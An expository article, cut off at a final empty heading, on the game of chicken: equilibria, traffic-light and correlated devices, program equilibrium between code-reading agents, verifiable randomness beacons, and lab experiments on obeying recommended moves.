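# Shared coins and turn-taking in the game of chicken between agents that can read each other

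## Chicken between programs that can read each other

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst when neither gives way. Its name comes from a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves is called a chicken. Game theorists use it to model disputes over something only one side can have, such as a right of way. A shared random signal or a rule of taking turns can settle who gives way, as a traffic light does for drivers. When the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, a program can check before it moves whether its opponent will keep to the arrangement, but it can also search the opponent's code for a way to profit from breaking the arrangement.

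Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, the other loses a few seconds. If both wait, both lose time, and if both go, they collide. Each car's best move is therefore the opposite of the other's. Driverless taxis have begun to meet each other in this way. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, described a face-off, filmed by pedestrians, between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger remarked that the manufacturers had trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but that robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

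### The payoffs

Each of the two agents either dares (goes) or yields (waits). Much of the literature writes these moves as D and C. An agent gets T if it dares and the other yields, R if both yield, S if it yields and the other dares, and P if both dare and crash. The game is chicken whenever T > R > S > P.

Two versions are enough to show most of what can happen. In each cell the row agent's payoff comes first.

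| Game A | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Row dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Game B | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
| Row dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Games A and B differ only in R, the payoff to each agent when both yield. In Game A, two agents that both yield lose little, as when two drivers slow down and edge past each other. In Game B, they waste most of the prize, as when both drivers wait and miss the only gap in the traffic.

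### Three equilibria in each game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both games have three equilibria. In two of these equilibria, one agent dares and the other yields. The agent that dares gets 5 and would drop to R by yielding, while the agent that yields gets 1 and would drop to 0 by daring. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 by daring instead, a gain of 1 in Game A and 3 in Game B. Both daring is not an equilibrium because either agent could get 1 instead of 0 by yielding.

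The remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each agent picks its move at random with fixed odds. An agent has reason to do this only if both moves pay the same on average, so each agent must dare just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let q be the probability that the opponent dares. Daring earns 5(1 − q), since a crash pays nothing. In Game A yielding earns 4(1 − q) + q, and the two are equal at q = 1/2. In Game B yielding earns 2(1 − q) + q, and the balance comes at q = 3/4. The general formula is

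q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The more an agent would gain by daring against a yielder, the more often its opponent has to dare to cancel the temptation.

| Mixed equilibrium | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each agent dares | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Probability of a crash | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Probability that exactly one yields | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Probability that both yield | 1/4 | 1/16 |
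| Expected payoff for each agent | 2.5 | 1.25 |

In Game B, the agents crash more than half the time, and their payoff of 1.25 is barely above the 1 an agent could get by always yielding to an opponent that always dares.

The mixed equilibrium of chicken treats the agents alike but leads to crashes. The two pure equilibria avoid crashes, but in each, one agent exploits the other by always daring while the other always yields. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use the same payoffs as Game A and call these two equilibria "unfair".

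### When sharing the winning role pays

Suppose the agents use a fair coin to decide which one dares, or take turns daring. They never crash, and each gets T half the time and S the other half, an average of (T + S)/2. With the payoffs above, that average is 3 in both games.

Whether a payoff of 3 is good depends on R. The two agents together collect T + S when only one of them dares and 2R when both yield, so sharing the winning role beats mutual yielding exactly when T + S is greater than 2R. T + S is 6 in both games. In Game A, 2R is 8, so mutual yielding is better, while in Game B it is 4, so sharing is better. Mixing the two, such as by both yielding on some days and tossing the coin on others, cannot beat the better one, because the mixture's payoff is an average of theirs.

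The coin is still useful in Game A for agents that cannot bind themselves. Both yielding is not an equilibrium there, so these agents cannot count on the payoff of 4, but the coin gives them 3, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium, in which each agent learns only its own recommended move and has reason to follow it, can do slightly better than the coin. In Game B, the coin beats every other arrangement that treats the agents equally.

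### Why identical agents need a label or a random draw

To share the winning role, the agents have to make different moves, which is hard when they are alike. A program without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so two copies given the same input either both yield or both dare. Letting the copies read each other does not help, since each then receives the same text.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *kidnapping and the game of chicken* ran into this problem. One proposed programs that recognise their own kind and calculate which of the two should take the larger share. Another pointed out that two exact copies would reach the same answer and both lose. The first commenter had been assuming that whoever runs the programs gives each of them a player number.

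Such a number is a label, meaning any difference between the agents that both can see and a rule can mention. "The car on the right goes first" uses position as a label. Labels prevent crashes, but a rule that uses only labels gives the prize to the same agent every time the same pair meets in the same roles, which exploits the other agent.

Independent coin tosses can also separate the agents, but not reliably. If each copy dares with probability q, their moves differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. A single coin that both agents see is one more identical input, so it can lead the copies to make different moves only if the rule ties the result to a label, as in "on heads, player 1 dares". A fair arrangement without crashes therefore uses a label to distinguish the agents and a shared coin (or the count of rounds, if they take turns) to keep the label from favouring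 one of them.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes agents that adjust their strategies by trial against each other. When two simple learners played chicken without an arrangement for who would yield, one ended up always daring and the other always yielding. Slight differences in their starting settings determined which one dared. They avoided the crash, but one exploited the other. Learners that took account of how their opponent learns could do this on purpose. One of them mostly dared and steered the other into yielding almost every time.

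### Games played by submitting programs

The standard model of agents that can read each other is the program game. Each player, a person or a company, submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move in the underlying game, here chicken, and the players collect the resulting payoffs. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the name "program equilibrium" to a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. The programs must always finish running, which Tennenholtz guaranteed by allowing no loops. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the model in experiments with language models.

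An obvious program to submit would be one that works out the opponent's move and plays the best reply, daring against a yielder and yielding against a darer. No move does better against a given opponent, but the other player chooses what that opponent will be. If that player submits a program that always dares, the best reply is to yield, so the program that reads its opponent gets 1 and the program that reads nothing gets 5. *Modal Chicken*, a forum post that builds players out of mathematical logic, gives an example in which CarefulBot, designed to swerve only if its opponent does not, gives way to NerveBot, which never swerves. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, proved a general version for games in which one player can simulate the other and then always plays a best reply. If a subsidy makes simulating profitable in itself, the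 simulator always does it, and the simulated player is in effect moving first, which in chicken means daring. The point is older than program games. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) credits Steven Brams with the phrase "paradox of omniscience" for games in which foreknowledge puts a player at a disadvantage. However, always daring works only against a program that gives way, and two players who both submit darers crash.

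To resist this treatment, a program needs a fallback move for when the other program does not accept the shared rule, and that move has to make refusal unprofitable. The harm it can do is limited by the other player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. If the opponent dares with probability q, yielding earns R(1 − q) + Sq, which is never less than S because R is greater than S. If the opponent always dares, yielding earns exactly S and daring back earns only P. The minmax payoff in chicken is therefore S, which is 1 in both games, and a program imposes it by always daring.

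Tennenholtz's basic program puts these pieces together. He wrote it for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the uncooperative move pays better whatever the other player does. Adapted to chicken, it has three lines:

```
IF opponent's code = my code THEN yield
ELSE dare
STOP
```

If both players submit this program in Game A, the texts match, both programs yield and each player gets 4. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program dares. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both yield, an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the plain game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea of cooperating with copies back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The texts must match exactly. Two versions that differ by one character both dare, which is the worst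 outcome for both players in chicken.

In Game B the same three lines are also a program equilibrium, but a poor one that gives each player 2. Exploitation is also still possible when programs can read each other's code. Tennenholtz's general construction gives each program its player's number, so two programs with identical text can make different moves. It is then also an equilibrium for both players to submit a text that has player 1 always dare and player 2 always yield, with daring as the fallback move. Player 2 gets 1 and could not get more by switching to another program.

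These are instances of Tennenholtz's theorem, which states that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and give every player at least the minmax payoff. Which payoffs are feasible depends on whether the programs share a source of randomness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes program games in which all programs receive a common random sequence from those in which each receives only its own. It restates Tennenholtz's theorem for the private case, where payoffs are feasible if players choosing independently of each other could produce them.

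For Game B that restriction has a price, and it is easy to work out. Suppose each player submits one fixed program, and each program draws its own random numbers. Equal payoffs then require both programs to dare with the same probability q, since the one that dares more often earns more. Each player expects

2(1 − q)² + 6q(1 − q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

The best value is q = 1/4, which gives each program 2.25 on average, though the programs still crash one time in sixteen. If they could see the same coin, they would average 3 each and never crash.

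## The traffic light and the public random number

A traffic light can be modeled as a fair coin that decides who goes first at a crossing. Half the time row's light is green and column's is red, and the other half it is the reverse. Each driver dares on green and yields on red, so the outcome is (dare, yield) or (yield, dare) with probability 1/2 each, where row's move is listed first. The drivers never crash, and each averages a payoff of 3 in both games.

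A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so the light always picks out one of the two pure Nash equilibria. Whichever colour comes up, each driver strictly prefers to obey as long as the other does, so they need no police officer to make them obey.

The even odds make the arrangement fair, but they don't affect drivers' reasons to obey the light. Those reasons would be the same if the light always gave green to the same road, although everyone on the other road would be exploited.

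The lecture notes *Correlated equilibrium* work through a version in which each driver's payoff is −100 for a crash, 1 for going alone and 0 for waiting. Drivers who randomise independently average 0 and crash about once in 10,000 meetings. With a traffic light, they average 1/2 and never crash.

### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1974) introduced the general idea behind the light in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, explain that Aumann was mainly interested in random events whose odds people may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. The special case in which everyone agrees on the odds became famous, and Rosenthal named it "correlated equilibrium" in 1974.

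Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of moves, one for each agent, from a probability distribution that both agents know. The mediator tells each agent its own move and nothing more. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can gain by departing from its recommendation when the other follows. In symbols, let p(m, o) be the probability that the mediator recommends m to an agent and o to its opponent, and let u(m, o) be the agent's payoff from those moves. For each agent, every recommendation m and every alternative m′ must satisfy

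Σ p(m, o) [u(m, o) − u(m′, o)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the opponent's moves o.

In chicken this gives four inequalities, one for each agent and each recommendation. Let r be the probability that only row dares, c that only column dares, x that both dare and crash, and y that both yield. If row hears "dare", the mediator has told column either to yield, with weight r, or to dare, with weight x. Obeying earns row Tr + Px and yielding earns Rr + Sx, so row obeys if (T − R)r is at least (S − P)x. Dividing the weights by r + x would turn them into probabilities but wouldn't change which side is larger. The other three conditions follow in the same way.

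| Recommendation | General condition | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hears "dare" | (T − R)r ≥ (S − P)x | r ≥ x | 3r ≥ x |
| Row hears "yield" | (S − P)c ≥ (T − R)y | c ≥ y | c ≥ 3y |
| Column hears "dare" | (T − R)c ≥ (S − P)x | c ≥ x | 3c ≥ x |
| Column hears "yield" | (S − P)r ≥ (T − R)y | r ≥ y | r ≥ 3y |

In Game A, each of the two outcomes where exactly one agent dares must be at least as likely as a crash and at least as likely as mutual yielding. In Game B, the temptation to dare against an agent that yields is three times as strong, so mutual yielding can be at most a third as likely as either outcome where exactly one agent dares.

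Only the differences T − R and S − P appear in the conditions. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017) use this fact in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell* to reduce any two-by-two game to a simpler one with the same correlated equilibria. The traffic light satisfies all four conditions because r = c = 1/2 and x = y = 0. So does every Nash equilibrium, which is a correlated equilibrium where the mediator's two recommendations are independent.

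### A device that pays 10/3

Aumann found a device for chicken that does better than any Nash equilibrium that treats the agents alike. His 1974 example had payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0. According to Kôno's *Noncooperative Game in Cooperation* (2009), the version with Game A's payoffs is in a textbook by Fudenberg and Tirole. A mediator draws one of three equally likely events and tells the row player only whether the first happened and the column player only whether the third did.

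| Event (probability 1/3 each) | Row hears | Column hears | Payoffs in Game A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | dare | yield | 5, 1 |
| Second | yield | yield | 4, 4 |
| Third | yield | dare | 1, 5 |

Each agent averages (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 10/3, a third of a point more than with the traffic light. Neither agent can gain by disobeying. An agent that hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring earns 5 and yielding would earn 4. An agent that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so obeying earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and daring would earn (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

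No symmetric correlated equilibrium of Game A pays more. Let s stand for both r and c, which are equal when the device treats the agents alike. Each agent's payoff is 6s + 4y. The four probabilities add up to one, so x + y + 2s = 1, and the shortfall from 10/3 is

10/3 − (6s + 4y) = (10/3)x + (2/3)(s − y).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, and neither can the second, because the agents obey only if s ≥ y. The shortfall is zero only when x = 0 and s = y, which is Aumann's device. An unequal device cannot raise the average of the two payoffs above this, because a mediator could assign the agents' roles by a fair coin toss, making it an equal device with the same average.

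The same calculation for Game B gives a payoff of 6s + 2y, which equals 3 − 3x − y. Any chance of a crash or of mutual yielding lowers this payoff, so private recommendations cannot improve on the plain coin, which gives 3.

For games like A, in which 2R is greater than T + S, Forges and Ray give a general formula. The best device never recommends a crash, and it picks each agent as the only one to dare with probability

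s = (T − R) / ((S − P) + 2(T − R)).

The worse the crash, the smaller s becomes and the more often the mediator can safely tell both agents to yield. In one example from the lecture notes, T = 3, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −10. This makes s 1/12, so the best device tells both agents to yield ten times in twelve. An agent that hears "yield" would gain 1 by daring if the other also heard "yield" and lose 10 if the other heard "dare". The other is ten times as likely to have heard "yield" as "dare", so the expected gain from daring equals the expected loss.

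This balance is a weakness of the best device. In Game A, an agent that hears "yield" is indifferent, so it loses nothing by disobeying. Kôno found other equilibria with the same three events, in which row dares up to half the time on hearing "yield" and column still does best by obeying. If row dares exactly half the time, it still averages 10/3, but column's average falls to 2 and the agents crash in one meeting out of six.

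A small change to the odds removes the indifference. Suppose the mediator tells only the first agent to dare 35% of the time, only the second 35% of the time, and both to yield the remaining 30%. Each agent then averages 3.3, and an agent that dares after hearing "yield" loses about 0.08 on average. Designers can increase this loss by moving the odds closer to those of the plain coin. Experimenters have tested whether people follow such recommendations.

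### Why the second event has to stay hidden

If both agents could see which of the three events had happened, nothing would change after the first and third. After the second, each would know that the other was about to yield, and would want to dare. The device gives higher payoffs than the light only because an agent told to yield doesn't know whether its opponent is about to dare.

Once both agents have seen any public signal, neither has private information left, and they face the plain game of chicken. For neither to gain by deviating, their moves after each signal must form a Nash equilibrium of that game. Averaged over all signals, their behaviour is then a weighted average of Nash equilibria. In Game A the three equilibria have payoffs (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.5, 2.5), so the two agents' payoffs never add up to more than 6, and an equal split never gives more than 3 each. Aumann's device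 gives them a total of 20/3. A traffic light counts as a public signal even though a driver may see only one of its faces, because green on one side always means red on the other.

A public coin can even do worse than no signal. In Aumann's original numbers, the coin gives each agent an average of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, while agents that randomise independently in the mixed equilibrium average 4⅔. The three-event device gives 5, and Amir and colleagues calculate a maximum of 5¼, which the mediator reaches if, half the time, it tells both agents to yield. The coin does worse than the mixed equilibrium because it prevents both agents from yielding at once, an outcome that has a high payoff and happens often in that equilibrium.

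Forges and Ray describe coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each agent either hands its move over to the device before hearing any recommendation or picks its own move without hearing one. In some games this allows better outcomes than ordinary correlated equilibrium, but when every player has only two moves, as in chicken, it allows exactly the same ones. An agent that refuses the device and always dares departs from it only when it would have heard "yield", so it gains or loses exactly what it would by disobeying that recommendation. Under both concepts, the other agent keeps following the device whatever the first one does. Programs that can read each other can do better, because each can dare if it finds that the other has refused. This is how Tennenholtz's three-line program gets each player 4 in Game A, more than any mediator's recommendations can.

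Private recommendations therefore matter most to agents that cannot bind themselves by showing their code. They also require a mediator, or encrypted messages in its place, to make the draw and keep the second event secret. If a program's source code contains its recommendation, or if its opponent can read its inputs as well as its code, the recommendation is no longer private and the device works no better than a public signal.

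### Can rational agents do without a mediator?

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued that correlated equilibrium does not depend on anyone making recommendations. His model lists all the ways the world might be, in enough detail that each entry includes every agent's move. Each agent has some information that narrows the list, and it picks the move with the highest expected payoff given that information. Aumann also assumed that the agents have a common prior, meaning that they would all have assigned the same probabilities to the entries before any of them learned anything. He proved that under these assumptions their joint moves follow a correlated equilibrium.

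The proof treats the true state of the world as the mediator's draw and each agent's own choice as its recommendation. An agent may know much more than its own move, but if yielding is its best move in every situation where it yields, then yielding is also best on average over those situations, and the inequalities compare these averages. Each agent makes a definite choice and need not toss a coin. The probabilities describe only the other agents' uncertainty about that choice.

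*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin 2016) illustrates the theorem with the payoffs of Game A. Ann and Bob both assign probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes without a crash. When Ann yields, she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or dare, and when she dares, she is sure that he will yield. Bob's beliefs mirror hers. Both act rationally, and together they reproduce the effect of Aumann's device without a mediator.

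However, the theorem does not guarantee such a good result. It implies only that the agents' play satisfies the inequalities, which also allow crashes. In Game A, a crash can be as likely as each of the two outcomes in which only one agent dares, so its probability can be as high as 1/3. In Game B, the limit is 3/5, higher than the mixed equilibrium's 9/16. Rational agents with a common prior still need a light, or some other reason to expect one outcome over another, to avoid crashes.

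Without the common prior, rationality rules out very little. Aumann noted that if each player may have its own prior, then in any two-player game without weakly dominated moves (moves that never do better than some other move and sometimes do worse), both players can expect nearly their highest possible payoff. Chicken has no such moves, so both agents could expect almost 5, because each is nearly certain that the other will yield. Both then dare, and they crash. Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

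Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected to Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view, on which rational agents assign probabilities to everything uncertain, including each other's choices. Gul asked what the prior describes. If it describes beliefs the agents actually held at some earlier time, nothing in Bayesian theory requires them to have agreed, and it is odd for an agent to have assigned a probability to its own future choice. If there was no earlier time, the list of possible worlds is only a way of writing down what each agent now believes about the world, about the other's beliefs, and so on. The prior is then a by-product of the notation, and it is unclear what anyone who assumes a common prior is accepting.

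Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If agents with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin finds this reply close to circular, since its first premise is already an informal statement of the common prior assumption. The criticism is fair, but the assumption can be given a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, showed that for two agents a weak form of the assumption is equivalent to there being no aspect of their beliefs on which they knowingly disagree. To get the form that Aumann's theorem requires, they added the conditions that neither agent is mistaken and that both take this for granted. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, had already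 derived a weakened common prior from the principle, which economists apply to markets, that there should be no opportunities for riskless profit.

For chicken, the dispute matters much less when there is an actual device. Drivers who can see the light do not need to agree on its odds, because obeying is best for each of them once the colour is known. Agents that receive private recommendations do need to agree on the odds, at least roughly. In Game A, an agent that hears "yield" obeys only if it thinks the other is at least as likely to have heard "dare" as "yield". If the mediator publishes the odds and the agents can check them, that explains why they agree, and Gul's objection applies only to agents that are supposed to coordinate without a device.

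### A random number that anyone can check

Two programs that meet online have no traffic light to coordinate them, so they need a random number that both can read and neither can influence. A randomness beacon publishes such a number at regular intervals. The League of Entropy, a group of independent organisations, runs a beacon called drand. Cloudflare's *Inside the Entropy*, which introduced the group, gives elections and lotteries as examples of decisions that need randomness people can verify.

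Drand derives its numbers from digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to the specification of Filecoin, a data-storage network that relies on drand, a group of n computers, called nodes, first runs a setup that creates one public key for the group and gives each node a share of the secret key, so no single computer holds the whole key. In every round, the nodes use their shares to make partial signatures on the same message, and any t of these combine into a full signature. A hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, then turns the signature into the random value for that round.

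The nodes cannot choose the result. In the version that drand's software documentation describes, the message they sign consists of the previous round's signature and the current round number. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* adds that any t valid partial signatures give the same full signature, so the nodes cannot try different combinations to get a number they like. A group of fewer than t nodes can neither predict nor bias the value.

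To check a value, a program needs the message m, the signature σ and the group's public key S. It tests whether

e(H(m), S) = e(σ, g₂).

Here H turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve, g₂ is a fixed public point, and e is a pairing, a function that takes two points. The signature is H(m) multiplied by the secret key, and the public key is g₂ multiplied by the same secret key. A pairing gives the same result whichever point is multiplied by the key, so the two sides are equal when the signature is genuine. The program then hashes the signature to get the random value. Since the message includes the round number, nobody can pass off an old value as a new one.

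### What two programs must fix beforehand

A program for Game B can use the beacon as its traffic light by extending Tennenholtz's program:

```
IF opponent's code is not the same as my code THEN dare, STOP
v = value of beacon K for round N
IF v is missing or its signature is false THEN yield, STOP
IF v is even THEN player 1 dares, player 2 yields
ELSE player 2 dares, player 1 yields
```

If both players submit this text before round N, each has an expected payoff of 3. As with Tennenholtz's program, a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players avoid the crashes that limited programs with separate random numbers to an expected payoff of 2.25. The pair is also an equilibrium in Game A, but the players would do better there with the plain program that yields to its copy.

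The program's code specifies which beacon to use, which round to read and which role each result gives. It also includes the beacon's public key K, which identifies the source, so the program does not have to trust whoever delivers the value.

The programs must name a specific round because a request to drand that names no round returns the latest value, according to drand's documentation. Two programs that ran a few seconds apart could then read different values. They would be tossing separate coins, and in a quarter of such cases both would dare. The round must also lie in the future when the players agree on it, since a player who may name a round that is already public can pick one it wins. If the two programs match, a player who learns early that it will lose still has no reason to switch to another program, because it gets 1 by yielding and could get no more by switching.

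Finally, the rule must assign roles by player label. The documentation's sample value, for round 367, ends in the hexadecimal digit 6, which is even, so player 1 would dare. Programs that play many games also need a fresh round for each game, or a way to combine the beacon's value with a game number the players agreed on beforehand. Otherwise a single draw decides all the games, and one player could lose them all.

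A program can confirm all these choices by reading its opponent's code before the random value exists, but it cannot confirm that the beacon's operators are honest. Any t nodes that collude can compute future values in private. They cannot change a value, because each message has only one valid signature, but they could tell a player which rounds to propose. Users must also trust that the setup left nobody with the whole secret key. With the beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), users must trust a single institution. NIST's signature on a value proves that the value came from NIST, but not that nobody there knew it earlier. Players who distrust every outside source can make a coin from their own sealed numbers.

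A beacon can also stop publishing values, or one player can block the other's access to it. The program above yields when it receives no value, so an outage never causes a crash. But a player who blocks only the opponent's access gets 5 when the draw is favourable and R when it is not, an average of 4.5 in Game A and 3.5 in Game B. If the program instead dares when it receives no value, a player who blocks the opponent's access averages only 0.5, but an outage that affects both programs makes them crash.

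## People given a recommended move

The argument for the traffic light assumes that each driver expects the other to obey it. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people obey such signals in chicken. They used four schemes that differ in their recommendations and payoffs.

The 192 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played in 16 sessions of 12 people. If one player dared and the other yielded, the darer got 9 and the yielder got 3. Each player got 7 if both yielded and nothing if both dared. Mutual yielding was worth more than sharing the winning role, as in Game A. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player dares 40% of the time and averages 5.4.

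Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents so that nobody could build a reputation. The experimenters announced the odds of the scheme to the whole room, and the computer then showed each person only their own recommended move. Nothing in the instructions urged people to obey. A quiz asked whether they were required to follow the recommendations, and the right answer was "false". Each session used one of these schemes:

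| Scheme | Both told to dare | Exactly one told to dare | Both told to yield | Average payoff if both obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| "Good" | 0 | 67% | 33% | 6.33 |
| "Bad" | 20% | 80% | 0 | 4.8 |
| "Very good" | 0 | 20% | 80% | 6.8 |

The coin scheme is the traffic light, and the "good" scheme is Aumann's three-event device. The "bad" scheme sometimes recommends moves that make both players crash. It is still a correlated equilibrium, since each player does best to obey if the other does, but it pays less than the 5.4 they could expect by ignoring it. Duffy and Feltovich included it because an earlier test of chicken had used only a scheme that raised payoffs, and people might have followed that one just for the extra money. The "very good" scheme pays the most but is not an equilibrium. It tests whether people will follow any recommendation that looks profitable,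 or obey just to please the experimenter.

### What people did

| | No recommendation | Coin | "Good" | "Bad" | "Very good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 67.2% | 73.3% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Expected if people ignored them | – | 50.0% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 58.0% |
| "Dare" followed | – | 56.7% | 73.5% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| "Yield" followed | – | 77.7% | 73.2% | 63.1% | 60.8% |
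| Crashes | 15.9% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Exactly one dares | 49.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Both yield | 34.3% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average payoff | 5.39 | 5.65 | 5.44 | 5.18 | 5.35 |

Without recommendations, people crashed in 15.9% of rounds, almost exactly the 16% that the mixed equilibrium predicts.

The second row of the table gives Duffy and Feltovich's calculation of how often people would match a recommendation if they ignored it and everyone played the mixed equilibrium. The "very good" scheme told people to yield nine times in ten, which they would often have done anyway, so they matched its recommendations 59.9% of the time, barely above the 58.0% expected if they had ignored them. Match rates for the coin and the "good" scheme were 17 and 20 percentage points above the rates expected from people who ignored the recommendations.

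The coin cut crashes by almost a third and raised the average payoff from 5.39 to 5.65. If all players had followed the coin, the average would have been 6, so they achieved less than half of the possible gain. Both players followed the coin in only 45% of pairings. The payoff differences between the four schemes were not statistically significant. Duffy and Feltovich attribute this to the small differences that theory predicts and to cautious tests that count each session as one observation, which left four observations per scheme.

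People obeyed the "bad" scheme much less often, although it is also an equilibrium. Part of the reason may be that a person who heard "dare" gained only a third of a point by obeying, even if the opponent obeyed too. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a person who heard "yield" in the "good" scheme gained only half a point by obeying, and 73% obeyed. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is hard to lead people into an equilibrium where they earn less than they could without it.

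### Why the "very good" scheme failed

A person who heard "yield" in the "very good" scheme could work out that there was an 8/9 chance the opponent had heard it too. If the opponent obeyed, yielding earned about 6.6 on average (7 × 8/9 + 3 × 1/9), while daring earned 8 (9 × 8/9). Daring therefore looked better the more a person trusted the opponent to obey.

People seem to have learned this as they played. They obeyed about three quarters of the recommendations to yield in the first five rounds, but only a little over half in the last five. By then, obeying and disobeying "yield" earned about the same, because enough people were daring to make disobeying risky. The scheme never recommended a crash, but people crashed in 16.9% of rounds, slightly more often than with no scheme.

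A referee suggested instead that people follow recommendations when the probabilities are easy to work out. In the coin and "good" schemes, the chance that the opponent was told to play a given move is always 0, 1/2 or 1. The "bad" scheme involves thirds and the "very good" scheme ninths, and people who cannot do the sums may choose roughly at random. The experiment cannot rule this out. However, confusion should fade with practice, and obedience to "yield" in the "very good" scheme started high and fell, which looks more like people learning that daring earned more.

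### How much doubt a recommendation can survive

Obeying is a best reply only for someone confident enough that the opponent will obey too. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, daring is the better move if the opponent is at least 60% likely to yield, and yielding is better if the opponent is at least 40% likely to dare. With the coin, 78% of those who heard "yield" yielded and 57% of those who heard "dare" dared, so obeying was still the better move in both roles. If opponents had always obeyed, the advantage would have been 2 points for obeying "dare" and 3 points for obeying "yield", but it was only about 0.9 and 0.8 points.

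The thresholds are the mixed equilibrium's probabilities of daring, so they depend on the payoffs. In Game A, an agent told to yield should obey if it is at least 50% sure that the other will dare. In Game B it has to be at least 75% sure, because it gives up more by yielding when the other also yields. If players in Game B followed "dare" only as often as these students did, agents told to yield would do better to dare.

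Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested more directly the effect of doubt about whether the opponent will obey. According to Duffy and Feltovich, the experiment used a version of chicken with payoffs of 48, 39, 9 and 3. It told only the first player to dare 37.5% of the time, only the second 37.5% of the time, and both to yield the remaining 25%. Forges and Ray's formula gives these probabilities for the best device, so a person told to yield had the same expected payoff from either move, even if the opponent was certain to obey. People still followed about 80% of the recommendations, and typically more when they played against a computer program that always obeyed.

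A robot opponent removes doubt about the opponent, but it also removes any feelings about what another person earns, so this increase doesn't measure the effect of doubt alone. Cason and Sharma found that doubt about the opponent, concern for the other's payoff and mistakes all contributed to disobedience. They concluded that people often reject recommendations, but Duffy and Feltovich thought this was too pessimistic given an 80% success rate.

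Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared the plain coin with Aumann's three-event device, using payoffs of 17, 14, 11 and 2 so that both schemes gave each player an average of 14 if everyone obeyed. The 96 participants, at the University of York, followed 78% of recommendations from the coin and 72% from the private device, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gap was clear only among people who heard "yield", of whom 88% obeyed the coin and 75% the private device. With the coin, they knew that the opponent had heard "dare", and they would earn 9 points less by disobeying if the opponent obeyed. With the private device, the opponent might also have heard "yield", so the expected loss from disobeying was only 3 points.

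"Dare" was the harder recommendation to follow under both schemes. With these payoffs, daring is worthwhile only if the opponent will yield at least 75% of the time. Under the private device, opponents told to yield did so 75.4% of the time, which made the values of daring and yielding nearly identical, and 65% of people dared when told to. With the coin, opponents yielded often enough to make daring worth about 1.5 points more than yielding, but only 69% of people dared when told to. Those who yielded instead either trusted their opponents less than they should have or preferred the safer move. Bone and colleagues suggest that some were trying to reach the outcome in which both players yield and earn the same.

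This caution did not prevent crashes. Every outcome except a crash gives a pair 28 points in total, so the crash rate can be calculated from average earnings. People crashed in about 8% of rounds with the coin and 12.5% with the private device, compared with the 6.25% predicted by the mixed equilibrium. Bone and colleagues ran no sessions without recommendations, so it is unclear whether people would have done better or worse without them.

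### When obeying means getting much less

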